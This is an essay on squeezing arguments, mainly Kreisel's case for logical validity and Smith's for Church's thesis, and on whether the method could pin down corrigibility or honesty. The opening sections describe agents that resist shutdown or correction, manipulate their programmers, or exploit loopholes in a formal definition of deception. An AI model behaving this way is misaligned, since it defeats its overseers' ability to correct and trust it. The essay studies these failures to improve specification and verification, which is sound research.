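# Can a squeezing argument fix the meaning of an alignment property such as corrigibility or honesty?

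## What a squeezing argument is and what it would have to do for an AI system

A squeezing argument shows that an informal notion, one that people explain only in words and examples, applies to exactly the same things as a mathematically defined one. The logician Georg Kreisel devised the method in the 1960s and applied it to logical validity. The name apparently came from the philosopher Hartry Field in 1989, as Dean and Kurokawa note in *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021).

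AI safety research also relies on informal notions. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept and not undermine correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Honesty is saying what one believes and not trying to create false beliefs. To prove that a system has such a property, rather than just test for it, researchers need a formal definition, and they then have to check whether it matches the informal notion. Nobody appears to have published a squeezing argument for either property.

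### The form of the argument

Take an informal notion I. Its extension is the set of things it applies to. Suppose that S is a formal condition strict enough that whatever meets it plainly falls under I, and that N is a formal condition loose enough that whatever falls under I plainly meets it. S is then the narrow condition and N the wide condition, and together they form a bracket around I. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, writes the argument in three lines, where e is any object of the kind in question:

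- If e is S, then e is I.
- If e is I, then e is N.
- If e is N, then e is S.

This fixes the extension of I because any object e either meets S or does not. If e meets S, it falls under I. If it does not, then it does not meet N either, because everything that meets N meets S. Since everything that falls under I meets N, e does not fall under I. So no borderline cases remain, even though nobody has defined I. In set notation, with |X| for the extension of X, the three lines give |S| ⊆ |I| ⊆ |N| ⊆ |S|. The chain begins and ends with the same set, so all the sets in it are equal.

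It is easy to find a sufficient condition and a necessary condition for a concept, but they don't determine which cases it covers unless everything that meets the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one. Smith's example is "tall", as people apply the word to men. Being over seven feet is sufficient for being tall, and being over five feet is necessary. A man of five foot ten meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, so the two conditions don't settle whether he is tall. A squeezing argument would also require every man over five feet to be over seven feet, which is false.

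Setting both figures at six feet would close the gap, since the narrow and wide conditions would then be the same. But people would dispute whether six feet is enough, or whether it is required, and no theorem would settle the matter. The result would be a stipulation or, more kindly, what Rudolf Carnap called an explication, which replaces a vague notion with a precise and useful one that need not have the same extension. A squeezing argument is worth having when the two conditions look different, one is evidently sufficient and the other evidently necessary, and it takes a proof to show that they coincide.

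Dean and Kurokawa divide a squeezing argument into three steps. The first is an informal argument that the narrow condition suffices for the notion, the second is an informal argument that the notion requires the wide condition, and the third is a mathematical proof that the two conditions have the same extension. The two informal arguments already imply half of the third step, that whatever meets the narrow condition also meets the wide one. Because this claim mentions only formal conditions, a mathematician can look for a counterexample, and a single one would show that at least one of the informal arguments is wrong. The other half, that whatever meets the wide condition also meets the narrow one, is the closing theorem and needs its own proof.

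Smith thinks we can prove things about a notion that has no definition, and gives an example from computability theory. Textbooks in that field prove that the primitive recursive functions, a precisely defined class, do not include every function that a person could calculate by following fixed rules. The textbooks rightly call this result a theorem, even though "calculate by following fixed rules" is an informal phrase.

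Smith is more cautious about where a squeeze can begin. People's first ideas about a notion tend to be a mix of conflicting ones. Someone has to choose one and make it more precise, still in ordinary words, before it is definite enough to bracket. A critic may then object that this more precise notion is not what they had in mind, and proving the theorem that completes the squeeze will not answer that objection.

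### Corrigibility and honesty before anyone formalises them

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the term corrigibility to the AI safety literature in *Corrigibility*. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite a rational agent's default incentives to resist. These incentives exist because an agent that pursues a goal will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on with the goal intact. They set at least four requirements for a corrigible agent.

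1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, the programmers' efforts to change it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least lets the programmers know.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agent that it builds must therefore be corrigible too.

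The words "at least" mean that the four criteria are requirements, so a faithful formal version of any of them could serve as a wide condition. They don't provide a narrow condition, because an agent might meet all four and still resist correction in a way that nobody thought to list.

A plausible formula can also be neither sufficient nor necessary for the concept it is meant to capture. Soares and colleagues consider a formula that counts an action as manipulative if it does worse than some alternative at the agent's ordinary task but lowers the chance that the programmers press the shutdown button. An agent's action might fit this formula without manipulating anyone. For example, the agent might go to extra trouble to make sure that a new subagent is corrigible, and the programmers, seeing this, might feel less need to press the button. Soares and colleagues add that many manipulative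 actions do not fit the formula. A squeezing argument therefore cannot use it as either the sufficient or the necessary condition for manipulation.

Researchers are still changing the notion of corrigibility. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers only tolerance of shutdown and compares two definitions of it. Elliott Thornley's 2024 definition requires an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, not to try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Thorstad's definition replaces the button with any request to shut down, applies only in specified circumstances, and drops the ban on causing the request. A system that foresees a catastrophe arising from its own plan and urges its operators to switch it off would violate Thornley's definition but satisfy Thorstad's. A wide condition that forbids such urging would be correct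 for one notion and mistaken for the other, so someone has to choose between them before the squeezing starts.

Honesty differs from accuracy, which is saying what is true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI weather reporter that receives figures for temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not sunshine, and is asked whether the sun was shining. If it reports its best guess, the answer is honest even if the guess is wrong. If it believes the sky was overcast but says the sun was out, and happens to be right, the answer is accurate but dishonest.

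Friedl and colleagues call saying what is true "truthfulness", whereas *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reserves "accuracy" for the match between a model's beliefs and the facts. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intention that the listener accept it. How much a model knows therefore doesn't settle whether it is honest. If a test of "honesty" rewards correct answers, a model can look more honest merely because it knows more.

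Even with accuracy set aside, people mean different things by "honesty", which is the sort of jumble Smith has in mind. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) finds no consensus on a definition and distinguishes epistemic honesty (candour about the limits of one's knowledge) from interactive honesty (objectivity, clarity and not spreading misinformation). A model that freely admits its ignorance but words its answers confusingly would do well on epistemic honesty and badly on interactive honesty.

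### What a proof about a definition leaves open

A proof about a formal definition protects people only if the definition captures the property they care about. This matters more now that AI systems write machine-checked proofs about software in bulk. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") describes a project in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries will not crash under stated conditions. Anthropic stressed that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in the proof. A decompression library that is proved not to crash might still unpack a file into the wrong contents.

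Somebody also has to write down how a program should behave before an AI can prove that it behaves that way, as the journalist Metz explains in *Cyber Defence*. This is manageable for crashes, since people broadly agree on what a crash is, but there is no such agreement about manipulation. An agent may also exploit a gap in the definition of manipulation. Soares and colleagues consider an agent whose utility function, the numerical score it tries to maximise, includes a penalty for deceiving its programmers. If the agent still has something to gain from misleading them, the penalty gives it a reason to search for ways of influencing their beliefs that fall outside the formal definition of "deception". A proof that such an agent never deceives anyone, in the defined sense, would not make the programmers any safer.

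A squeezing argument addresses only this gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats building a system that meets its specification, and verifying that it does, as research areas separate from work on the specification itself, such as finding its loopholes. A squeeze belongs with the work on specifications. It would not fix later mismatches, such as those that arise with FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular language model produced a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve exists as a paper, a formal protocol and running code, and the team does not promise that the three agree. A person has to read the formal statements and check. Nor would a squeeze help if the software that checks proofs were faulty. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$,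 Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists four conditions under which an accepted proof guarantees that a deployed system is safe, and one is that the checker accepts only genuine proofs.

Protection requires only the narrow condition, S. If every system that meets S is corrigible, then a proof that a given system meets S is enough to rely on, regardless of N. But S would be useless if only an inert machine could meet it, because it would rule out every system that anybody wants to build. The wide condition, N, and the closing theorem together imply that a system that does not meet S is not corrigible, so its developer cannot reply that the test was stricter than the notion of corrigibility.

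### One domain for both conditions

Smith's three lines concern an object "of the appropriate kind". In logic the kind is easy to settle, because the objects are sentences or arguments in a single formal language. For AI systems, several kinds of object are candidates, and researchers have used many of them.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* ascribes safety to a program. A proof of safety usually relies on an invariant, which is a property that holds in every initial state, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out a violation. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ascribe their shutdown property to a policy, which is a rule that gives an agent's action for each thing it may observe. Their running example is a chatbot that developers have trained to keep a user talking. The policy determines how the chatbot steers the conversation and whether it really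 stops when told to. But their definition also depends on whether the user asks for shutdown when it is needed, so the same policy can satisfy the definition with an attentive user and fail it with a careless one. They accept this and describe the property as one that the agent and the human have jointly, which means they are ascribing it to a policy paired with a human.

Soares and colleagues place their formal requirements on the utility function. For instance, it must give the agent an incentive to shut down once someone has pressed the shutdown button, and no incentive to stop anyone from pressing it. Friedl and colleagues first define honesty for single answers. They call a policy honest if it gives only honest answers, and an agent honest if it adopts an honest policy however its environment changes. Developers choose a training strategy, which consists of an objective, a way of gathering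 data and a learning algorithm. The strategy itself is neither honest nor dishonest, though the agents it produces may be.

The narrow and wide conditions must apply to the same kind of object. Suppose the narrow condition, S, applies to utility functions and the wide condition, N, applies to policies. Then "Whatever is N is S" makes no sense, because a policy is not a utility function. Counting a policy as S whenever some acceptable utility function would lead to it would make the claim meaningful, but an unacceptable utility function may lead to the same policy. If corrigibility is partly a matter of what the agent is aiming at, the revised S is no longer sufficient for corrigibility, as the squeezing argument requires.

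Carey and Everitt face this problem with the criterion that an agent should not *attempt* to manipulate its programmers. Attempts involve intentions, but their definition covers only behaviour and its consequences. They think the behavioural version compensates by being easier to test, since testers don't need access to the system's internals. That is a reason to prefer it for testing, but not to think it has the same extension as the notion in the four criteria.

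A record of behaviour is not enough to establish honesty. Two systems can produce the same sentence when only one of them believes it, so the objects in the domain have to be systems together with their beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing is pressuring it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. This definition makes beliefs testable, but a sceptic could accept every measurement and still doubt that the unpressured answer is what the model believes.

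## Logical validity: the argument that worked

Kreisel set out his argument in "Informal Rigour and Completeness Proofs", a 1967 paper that grew out of a 1965 talk in London. A sentence is logically valid if its form alone guarantees that it is true. "If every dog barks and Rex is a dog, then Rex barks" is valid because it stays true whatever "dog", "barks" and "Rex" stand for. According to Dean and Kurokawa, Kreisel meant the notion of validity that mathematicians had used since at least the mid-nineteenth century, and he wrote little about everyday reasoning.

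The argument covers first-order languages. These have names, predicates for properties and relations, connectives such as "not" and "if", and the quantifiers "every" and "some", which range over objects but not their properties. To interpret such a language, one picks a domain (the collection of objects the quantifiers range over), an object for each name, and the objects or pairs of objects to which each predicate applies. Kreisel calls the result a structure and explains validity as truth in all structures. A set-theoretic model is a structure whose domain is a set.

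His narrow condition is derivability, which means that one can reach the sentence from no premises by the rules of a fixed proof system. His wide condition is truth in all set-theoretic models. The argument has three premises:

1. If a sentence is derivable, it is valid.
2. If a sentence is valid, it is true in all set-theoretic models.
3. If a sentence is true in all set-theoretic models, it is derivable.

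The third premise, the closing theorem, is the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in his 1929 dissertation. It shows that every first-order sentence that is true in all models can be derived using the rules of first-order logic. Together, the three premises imply that the derivable sentences, the valid sentences and the sentences true in all models are the same.

### Why the informal premises are persuasive

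The rules of a proof system are few and simple. One rule allows the step from "A and B" to "A", and another allows the step from "everything is F" to "Rex is F". Anyone who understands "and" and "everything" can see that these steps never lead from truth to falsehood in any structure. A derivation is a finite chain of such steps, so its last line is also true in every structure. Kreisel also had a historical argument for the first premise. Logicians recognised Gottlob Frege's rules as valid after they had forgotten Bernard Bolzano's early definition of consequence and before Alfred Tarski rediscovered it, so they must have been judging the rules by an informal notion of validity they already had.

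This reasoning will not persuade anyone who doubts the rules. Intuitionists, who think that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a proof of it, reject the classical principle that every statement is either true or false. Field has also pointed out that the argument gives no independent assurance that derivable sentences are true, since it assumes that the rules are sound. Kreisel could accept these limits because he was writing for people who already reasoned classically, and he allowed that other schools of mathematics had their own notions of validity.

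The second premise, that a sentence true in all structures is true in all set-theoretic models, needs even less argument, because those models are structures. Kreisel thought that people accept this premise as soon as they grant that logic applies to mathematical structures.

The converse is less obvious, because "all structures" may go beyond sets. The universe of all sets, for instance, is too large to be a set, yet set theorists make claims about it. Kreisel's premises rule out a sentence that is true in every set-theoretic model but false in a structure that large. If a sentence is false in some structure of any size, it isn't valid, so by the first premise it isn't derivable, and by the completeness theorem it is then false in some set-theoretic model.

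Most commentators think Kreisel's informal notion of validity differs from the formal one only in also covering structures too large to be sets. Dean and Kurokawa doubt this, because mathematicians began to distinguish sets from larger collections only around 1900, and the notion of validity that interested Kreisel is older. The squeezing argument works whoever is right, as long as "structure" covers the set-theoretic models and the rules preserve truth in every structure it covers.

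*Validity, the Squeezing Argument and Alternative Semantic Systems* (Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes, 2012) gives another reason why the two informal premises look so safe. One derivation is enough to show that a sentence is valid, and one countermodel is enough to show that it is not. Either is much easier to handle than a claim about all derivations or all models.

### A worked example

Let R be any relation, and take two sentences:

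- A: Some x bears R to every y. (∃x∀y Rxy)
- B: For every y, some x bears R to it. (∀y∃x Rxy)

To derive B from A, assume A and let a be an object that bears R to everything. Take any object b. Since a bears R to b, something bears R to b. The reasoning didn't depend on which object b was, so every object has something that bears R to it, which is B. The sentence "if A then B" is therefore derivable, and by the first premise it is valid. So we know, without checking populations one by one, that if somebody admires everybody, then everybody has an admirer.

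The converse, "if B then A", is not valid. Let the domain be the natural numbers and let R mean "is greater than". B is then true, because for every number there is a greater one. A is false, because a number greater than every number would have to be greater than itself. This is a countermodel, so by the second premise "if B then A" is not valid, and by the first premise it is not derivable either.

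The two informal premises settle both of these cases without the completeness theorem, which adds that every first-order sentence has either a derivation or a countermodel. If some sentence had neither, the informal premises would leave its validity open. *The Prehistory of the Subsystems of Second-Order Arithmetic*, a 2016 history of the subject, reports that Gödel thought of completeness as a kind of decidability, since either finitely many inferences establish a sentence or a counterexample refutes it. But the theorem doesn't provide a method for finding out which, so failing to find a derivation after a year of searching doesn't show that none exists.

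### How few countermodels are enough

The countermodel to "if B then A" used only the natural numbers. Smith gives a version of the squeeze in which the wide condition is having no countermodel whose domain is the natural numbers. He states it for arguments, where a countermodel makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

Smith's condition is weaker than truth in all models, which makes the second premise harder to deny. People who disagree about how many sets there are, or about whether a domain can be too large to be a set, can still agree that an argument is invalid if one can reinterpret it as being about the natural numbers so that its premises are true and its conclusion false. The weaker condition requires a stronger closing theorem, which must show that every argument without a derivation has a countermodel in the natural numbers. The usual proof of completeness shows this.

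If "=" has a fixed meaning in the language, the wide condition must allow finite domains as well as the natural numbers. Otherwise "there are at least two things" would meet the condition, because it is true whenever the domain is the natural numbers, though nobody can derive it from logic alone.

Kreisel thought Gödel had in effect used the natural-number version himself. Dean and Kurokawa note that a fully precise definition of truth in all models may not have appeared in print until 1956, which raises the question of how Gödel could have proved a theorem about it in 1929. Kreisel's answer was that Gödel took it as obvious that a valid sentence is true in all models on the natural numbers, then proved that any sentence true in all those models is derivable.

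The squeezing argument fails if the wide condition is too weak. Suppose the condition required only that a sentence have no countermodel with a finite domain. Every valid sentence would meet it, but so would some sentences that aren't derivable. One example is "if R is transitive and nothing bears R to itself, then there is an object to which nothing bears R". This sentence is true in every finite domain, but it is false in the natural numbers when R means "is greater than", because every number has a greater one. Validity would still lie between derivability and the wide condition, but those two conditions would no longer pick out the same sentences.

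Countermodels on the natural numbers whose relations a program can compute are not enough either, because some sentences true in all such models are not derivable. Paul Bernays showed that relations definable in the language of first-order arithmetic are enough. By the early 1950s, logicians had shown that a small part of that class, only slightly beyond the computable relations, is enough.

### The price of the closing theorem

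Computable countermodels are not enough, so the closing theorem depends on the existence of sets of numbers that no program can compute. Eastaugh (2026), in *From foundations to applications*, measures this dependence with reverse mathematics, a branch of logic that works out which axioms a theorem needs. Logicians start from a weak base theory, RCA₀, which contains basic arithmetic, a limited form of induction, and an axiom guaranteeing that the computable sets exist. They then prove in RCA₀ that a theorem is equivalent to some further axiom. For the completeness theorem, that axiom is weak König's lemma.

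Weak König's lemma says that if a tree starts from a single point, forks at most two ways at every point, and has infinitely many points, then it has an infinite path. At each fork along the way, at least one branch leads to infinitely many points, so one can take that branch and never get stuck. But there may be no program that can tell which branch it is. The logician Stephen Kleene constructed an infinite tree of this kind that a program can compute, although no program can compute an infinite path through it.

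The proof of completeness uses trees like this. It starts with a consistent set of premises, meaning one from which no contradiction follows. Logicians list all the sentences of the language and fork the tree at each one, adding the sentence on one branch and its negation on the other. At each level, they cut off any branch that yields a contradiction through a proof no longer than the branch itself. Because the premises are consistent, some branch survives at every level, so the tree has an infinite path. For every sentence in the language, this path includes either the sentence or its negation, without contradiction. With some extra care over naming objects, logicians can turn the path into a model in which all the premises are true.

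Eastaugh's example is Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. The example argument has the theory's axioms as premises and "0 = 1" as its conclusion. Assuming the axioms are consistent, "0 = 1" cannot be derived from them. A countermodel would be a model of the axioms, but any set of numbers that codes such a model, including which sentences are true in it, is non-computable. If only computable sets existed, this argument would have neither a derivation nor a countermodel, and the squeeze would fail. Eastaugh concludes that anyone who accepts Kreisel's argument must also accept weak König's lemma and the existence of non-computable sets. Kreisel knew roughly what the completeness theorem requires, and he appears to have been the first to point out, in 1950, that a special case of König's more general lemma is enough to prove it.

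Most mathematicians find this requirement trivial, because they already accept much larger and stranger sets. Adding weak König's lemma to RCA₀ doesn't even prove any new statements purely about natural numbers. Kreisel thought the argument was more convincing because its proof required so little and didn't rely on exotic infinite sets. But someone who believes only in sets that a program can compute can't use the argument, even if they accept both informal premises.

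### Whose notion of validity?

Field's *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008) presents Kreisel's argument as a proof that the intuitive notion of validity has the same extension as the model-theoretic one. Smith thinks this claims too much, because there is no single intuitive notion to capture. For example, in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so "it is raining and it is not raining, therefore the moon is made of cheese" is valid. Relevance logicians object that the premises have nothing to do with the conclusion. Another example is "the cup contains some water, so it contains some H₂O molecules". If water is necessarily H₂O, the premise can't be true while the conclusion is false, but people may still hesitate to call this a matter of logic. Smith doubts that untutored intuition settles whether such arguments are valid.

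Smith treats this jumble of ideas as the first of three levels of concept. The second is a more precise notion developed from it, which in Kreisel's case is classical validity in virtue of form, or truth in all structures. The third consists of formal notions, such as derivability in a given system and truth in all models.

The squeezing argument connects the sharpened notion of validity with the formal ones. A relevance logician could still sharpen our jumbled idea of validity differently, but the argument shows that, surprisingly, one can stop sharpening early. The phrase "true in all structures" leaves open what structures are made of and how large they can be, yet it already determines which first-order sentences are valid. Smith takes the same view of Church's thesis, that the functions people can calculate by fixed rules are exactly those a computer program can compute.

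Kreisel's position falls between the two. He explained validity as truth in all structures, as Smith says, but he denied that the notion had been vague before anyone related it to formal notions, which seems closer to Field's view. His focus on mathematics makes this denial easier to defend. Mathematicians of the period reasoned classically and largely agreed about what followed from what, so their notion of validity may already have been more precise than the everyday one.

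The philosopher John Etchemendy raises a different challenge. He thinks the model-theoretic definition may leave out some intuitively valid arguments. One candidate is the inference from "0 is F", "1 is F", "2 is F" and so on for every number, to "every number is F". It has countermodels, because some models of first-order arithmetic contain objects beyond 0, 1, 2 and the rest. If it is nevertheless valid, then the second premise is false. Etchemendy does accept the half of Kreisel's result that uses only the narrow condition and the closing theorem. Whatever is true in all models is derivable, and whatever is derivable is valid, so the model-theoretic definition never counts an invalid first-order sentence as valid.

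Dean and Kurokawa (*Journal of Philosophical Logic*, 2026) treat the squeezing argument as one case of a broader method that Kreisel called informal rigour. Their schema has two stages. In the first, one reflects on an informal notion and writes down principles about it, including some that link it to mathematically defined notions. Reflection may also suggest a new notion with its own principles. In the second, one adds all these principles to a mathematical theory and tries to derive either the answer to an open question or an exact definition of the informal notion. A squeezing argument is the case in which the linking principles give a sufficient condition and a necessary condition, and the result is a definition.

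They carry this out in full for validity. The mathematical theory is RCA₀ together with weak König's lemma. They add one undefined predicate, for "valid", and two principles about it, Kreisel's first two premises. They can then derive that the predicate applies to exactly those sentences that are true in all models. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must also reject one of the two principles or one of the axioms. The philosopher Volker Halbach would rather define validity than leave it as an undefined predicate, and he thinks an analysis of validity should be obviously adequate, without needing an ingenious proof. Dean and Kurokawa reply on Kreisel's behalf that the match between the informal and formal notions needs a proof because it is not obvious.

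### Rival structures

Even with a sharpened notion of validity, someone must still decide which structures the wide condition should range over. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes argue that this can be a serious problem, using Aristotle's theory of the syllogism as their example. Its sentences take four forms: "every x is y", "no x is y", "some x is y" and "not every x is y". In the 1970s, the logician John Corcoran formalised Aristotle's rules of deduction and proved them complete for an interpretation in which terms stand for non-empty sets and "every x is y" is true when the set for x is contained in the set for y.

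But the same rules are also sound and complete for at least three other kinds of interpretation. In one, terms stand for points in an abstract ordering, which some scholars connect with degrees of abstraction. Another uses first-order models of axioms that copy Aristotle's rules. In the third, Leibniz gave each term a pair of numbers with no common factor. "Every x is y" is true when each of y's numbers divides the corresponding number of x. If "human" gets (10, 21) and "animal" gets (2, 3), then "every human is an animal" is true, because 2 divides 10 and 3 divides 21.

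All four kinds of interpretation make the same syllogisms valid, but they differ when the language is extended. Leibniz's numbers no longer work once the language includes negative terms such as "non-human", whereas sets can handle them. Sets make "every x is x" true automatically, although Corcoran's rules don't allow anyone to derive it. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes argue that informal validity was never tied to one small language, so the four interpretations can't all be adequate accounts of it. They see no clear criteria for choosing between them. If some of the structures don't represent real possibilities, a sentence or argument might have a "countermodel" and still be valid, which would make the second premise false.

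This objection weakens the reasons for believing the second premise more than the premise itself. The four interpretations agree about every argument in Aristotle's original language, so a convincing case for the premise under one of them would establish it for all four. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes themselves accept that a squeeze may succeed where there are compelling reasons to choose a particular class of structures. First-order logic seems to be such a case, at least in Smith's version. It is hard to see how an argument could be valid in virtue of its form if another argument of the same form, about ordinary numbers, has true premises and a false conclusion.

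Bezerra and Venturi (2021) argue in *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* that arguments like Kreisel's fail to pick out a single informal notion of validity, and they take this to support a form of logical pluralism. The logician Stephen Read had made the related point that anyone who trusts a proof system and has a completeness theorem for it can run a similar argument, whether the system is classical, intuitionistic or relevant.

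This is one reason to read the result as an explication in Carnap's sense, which doesn't require the informal and formal notions to have had the same extension all along. Kreisel and the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel discussed the comparison with Carnap in print, though Kreisel was unhappy that the discussion paid too little attention to the mathematics. Explication seems the right word for the move from the jumble to classical validity, since other choices were available. It fits the next move less well, because anyone who accepts the classical notion and Kreisel's premises has no further choice about which first-order sentences are valid.

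### Why the argument fails for second-order logic

Second-order languages quantify over properties as well as objects, so they can express induction in a single sentence: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Kreisel's first two premises are as plausible for these languages as before, provided that the rules are sound, but there is no completeness theorem.

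The reason is that there is a second-order sentence P, combining induction with a few basic facts about arithmetic, that is true in exactly the structures with the same form as the natural numbers. Let A be any sentence of arithmetic. Then "if P then A" is true in all models exactly when A is true of the natural numbers. Suppose there were a sound and complete proof system whose rules a machine could check. A program could then list the derivable sentences one by one. By picking out those of the form "if P then A", it could list every A that is true of the natural numbers and no others. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can do this.

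So every sound proof system of this kind misses some second-order sentence that is true in all models. Adding rules can narrow the gap between provability and truth in all models, but can't close it. An alignment property could face the same obstacle if its narrow condition is that a proof exists.

Some of these sentences are also strange candidates for logical truths. The continuum hypothesis states that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Yet there is a second-order sentence that is true in all models if the hypothesis is true, and another that is true in all models if it is false. Etchemendy points out that the model-theoretic definition therefore makes either the hypothesis or its negation a matter of logic.

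Logicians can get a complete proof system back by allowing more models. In a Henkin model, the quantifiers over properties range over a chosen collection of subsets of the domain, which need not include every subset. Eastaugh notes that reverse mathematics interprets second-order arithmetic this way, which in effect makes it a first-order theory with two kinds of object. But a sentence about "every property" may then have a countermodel only because the collection leaves some properties out. People who really mean every property will not accept that as a countermodel, so they have no reason to accept the second premise.

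## Computation: one notion that was squeezed and one that resists

Effective computability also has a worked-out squeezing argument. A function on the natural numbers is effectively computable if a person could find its value for any input by following fixed rules, without ingenuity, in finitely many steps. In 1936 Alonzo Church proposed that these functions are exactly the recursive ones, a mathematically defined class. Alan Turing arrived at the same class that year by describing simple machines. Almost everyone accepts Church's thesis, but many logicians have followed Stephen Kleene in thinking that nobody can prove it, because "effectively computable" is too vague.

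### Smith's squeeze

Smith (2013), in *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems*, attempts an informal proof about a notion he has already sharpened, that of an algorithm. An algorithm is a procedure that someone can specify completely in advance. Each step is small enough for someone with limited mental resources to carry out, the rules settle what to do next, and any output arrives after finitely many steps. The calculation can take any number of steps and use any amount of paper.

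The narrow condition is that a function is recursive, meaning that it can be built from a few trivial functions, such as adding one, using three operations. The first feeds the output of one function into another. The second computes each value of a function from the previous value. The third searches through 0, 1, 2, ... for the first number that passes a computable test, provided that there always is one. For example, the whole-number part of the square root of 30 is the first y such that (y + 1)² is greater than 30, which is 5. A person could carry out all three operations by following rules, so every recursive function is effectively computable.

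The wide condition is computability by a type of algorithm that Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii described in the 1950s. The data form a finite network of cells that can grow during the calculation. Each cell holds one of finitely many symbols and links to a limited number of other cells. At each step, the algorithm follows a finite list of rules to inspect and change only a patch of limited size. A Turing machine is the special case in which the cells form a line. The argument that every effectively computable function meets this condition is that a limited calculator can take in only a limited amount at once, so it needs more steps to examine more.

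The closing theorem is that every function computable in this way is recursive. The proof represents each state of the network by a number. Each step changes only a small patch of the network by fixed rules, so a recursive function can turn the number for one state into the number for the next. The search operation then finds the first state at which the algorithm stops, and another recursive function computes the answer from that state's number.

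This is easier to prove than Gödel's completeness theorem, and most of the doubt is about the wide condition. Smith warns that the core of the argument is contentious. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, object that an algorithm need not fit Kolmogorov's restrictions on states. But Smith only needs every computable *function* to have some algorithm that fits those restrictions. Another algorithm for the same function might multiply whole matrices in a single step, but that step is not small in Smith's sense, and we can break it into smaller ones.

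Smith replies to Kleene that a vague description can have an exact extension. If someone waves an arm and says "the men over there are great logicians", the words "over there" are vague. But if Gödel, Church and Kleene are the only men nearby, the speaker clearly means them. As far as Smith knows, nobody has described a series of functions that goes gradually from computable to uncomputable, as a series of men can go gradually from short to tall.

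A term can also be ambiguous between several exact notions. Smith borrows an example from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In Euler's formula, the number of a polyhedron's vertices minus its edges plus its faces is 2. A cube with a cubic cavity inside has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. It refutes the formula only if it counts as a polyhedron, and earlier uses of the word may not settle that.

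"Computable" is similarly ambiguous until one decides whether it covers everything a machine might conceivably do. A conceivable machine might take one second over its first step, half a second over the next, a quarter over the one after, and so on. In two seconds it could list every theorem of first-order logic, and so decide whether any given sentence is valid. No recursive function can decide this for every sentence. The machine would be a counterexample to Church's thesis if "computable" meant "computable by any imaginable device", but it isn't one as Smith reads the thesis, because it takes infinitely many steps.

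### Postulates instead of a particular machine

Dershowitz and Gurevich avoid committing themselves to networks, tapes or any other layout of data. They propose four postulates about algorithms, which in outline are:

1. An algorithm moves from state to state in separate steps, and each state determines the next.
2. Each state is a structure, meaning a collection of objects with operations on them, and it makes no difference what the objects are.
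3. A fixed, finite description governs the steps, so no step involves exploring an unlimited amount of the current state.
4. At the start, the algorithm has only operations that are undeniably computable.

The second postulate excludes very little, because strings, graphs, lists and matrices are all structures. The first three postulates allow algorithms that work on real numbers with infinite precision. The fourth rules out these algorithms, along with any that start with a built-in method for telling which equations have whole-number solutions. For functions on numbers, the formal version of the fourth postulate specifies basic arithmetic instead of mentioning computability, which avoids the apparent circularity.

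Dershowitz and Gurevich prove that if an algorithm satisfies all four postulates, the numerical function it computes is recursive. They use an earlier theorem that, for any algorithm satisfying the first three postulates, some abstract state machine matches it step for step. An abstract state machine is a program that updates a structure by simple conditional rules. The fourth postulate then ensures that the machine computes a recursive function. In a squeezing argument, the narrow condition would again be recursiveness, the wide condition would be that some algorithm satisfying the postulates computes the function, and their theorem would be the closing theorem.

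The logician Yiannis Moschovakis disputes the first postulate. He thinks an algorithm is a recursive definition, which specifies a function partly in terms of itself, and that a machine passing through states is only one way of implementing it. Dershowitz and Gurevich answer that such a definition leaves open how to evaluate it, so it describes an algorithm only partly. They add that anyone who agrees with Moschovakis can read the postulates as describing implementations. That seems to be enough for Church's thesis, because if every algorithm in Moschovakis's sense has an implementation that computes the same function, the disagreement doesn't affect which functions are computable.

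*What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) reports a more general objection, that such a proof merely turns Church's thesis into a new thesis that the postulates are right. The usual reply is that every proof needs starting assumptions. Moving the disagreement to the postulates is also useful, because a critic now has to say which postulate is false and describe an algorithm that violates it.

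### Why agreement between definitions is not a squeeze

Textbooks often support Church's thesis in another way, by pointing out that very different definitions of computability all picked out the same functions. Church, Turing, Kleene, Emil Post and others started from ideas that included rules for rewriting expressions, machines with tapes and systems of equations. Their agreement is good evidence that this class of functions is a natural one, and that its boundary doesn't depend on the quirks of any one definition.

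But each equivalence proof relates one formal definition to another. Every definition on the list is evidently sufficient for computability, because a person could follow the rules. None of the proofs shows that a computable function has to meet any of the definitions. For a squeezing argument, the definitions therefore provide many narrow conditions but no wide one. Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error, in which all the definitions miss the same computable functions.

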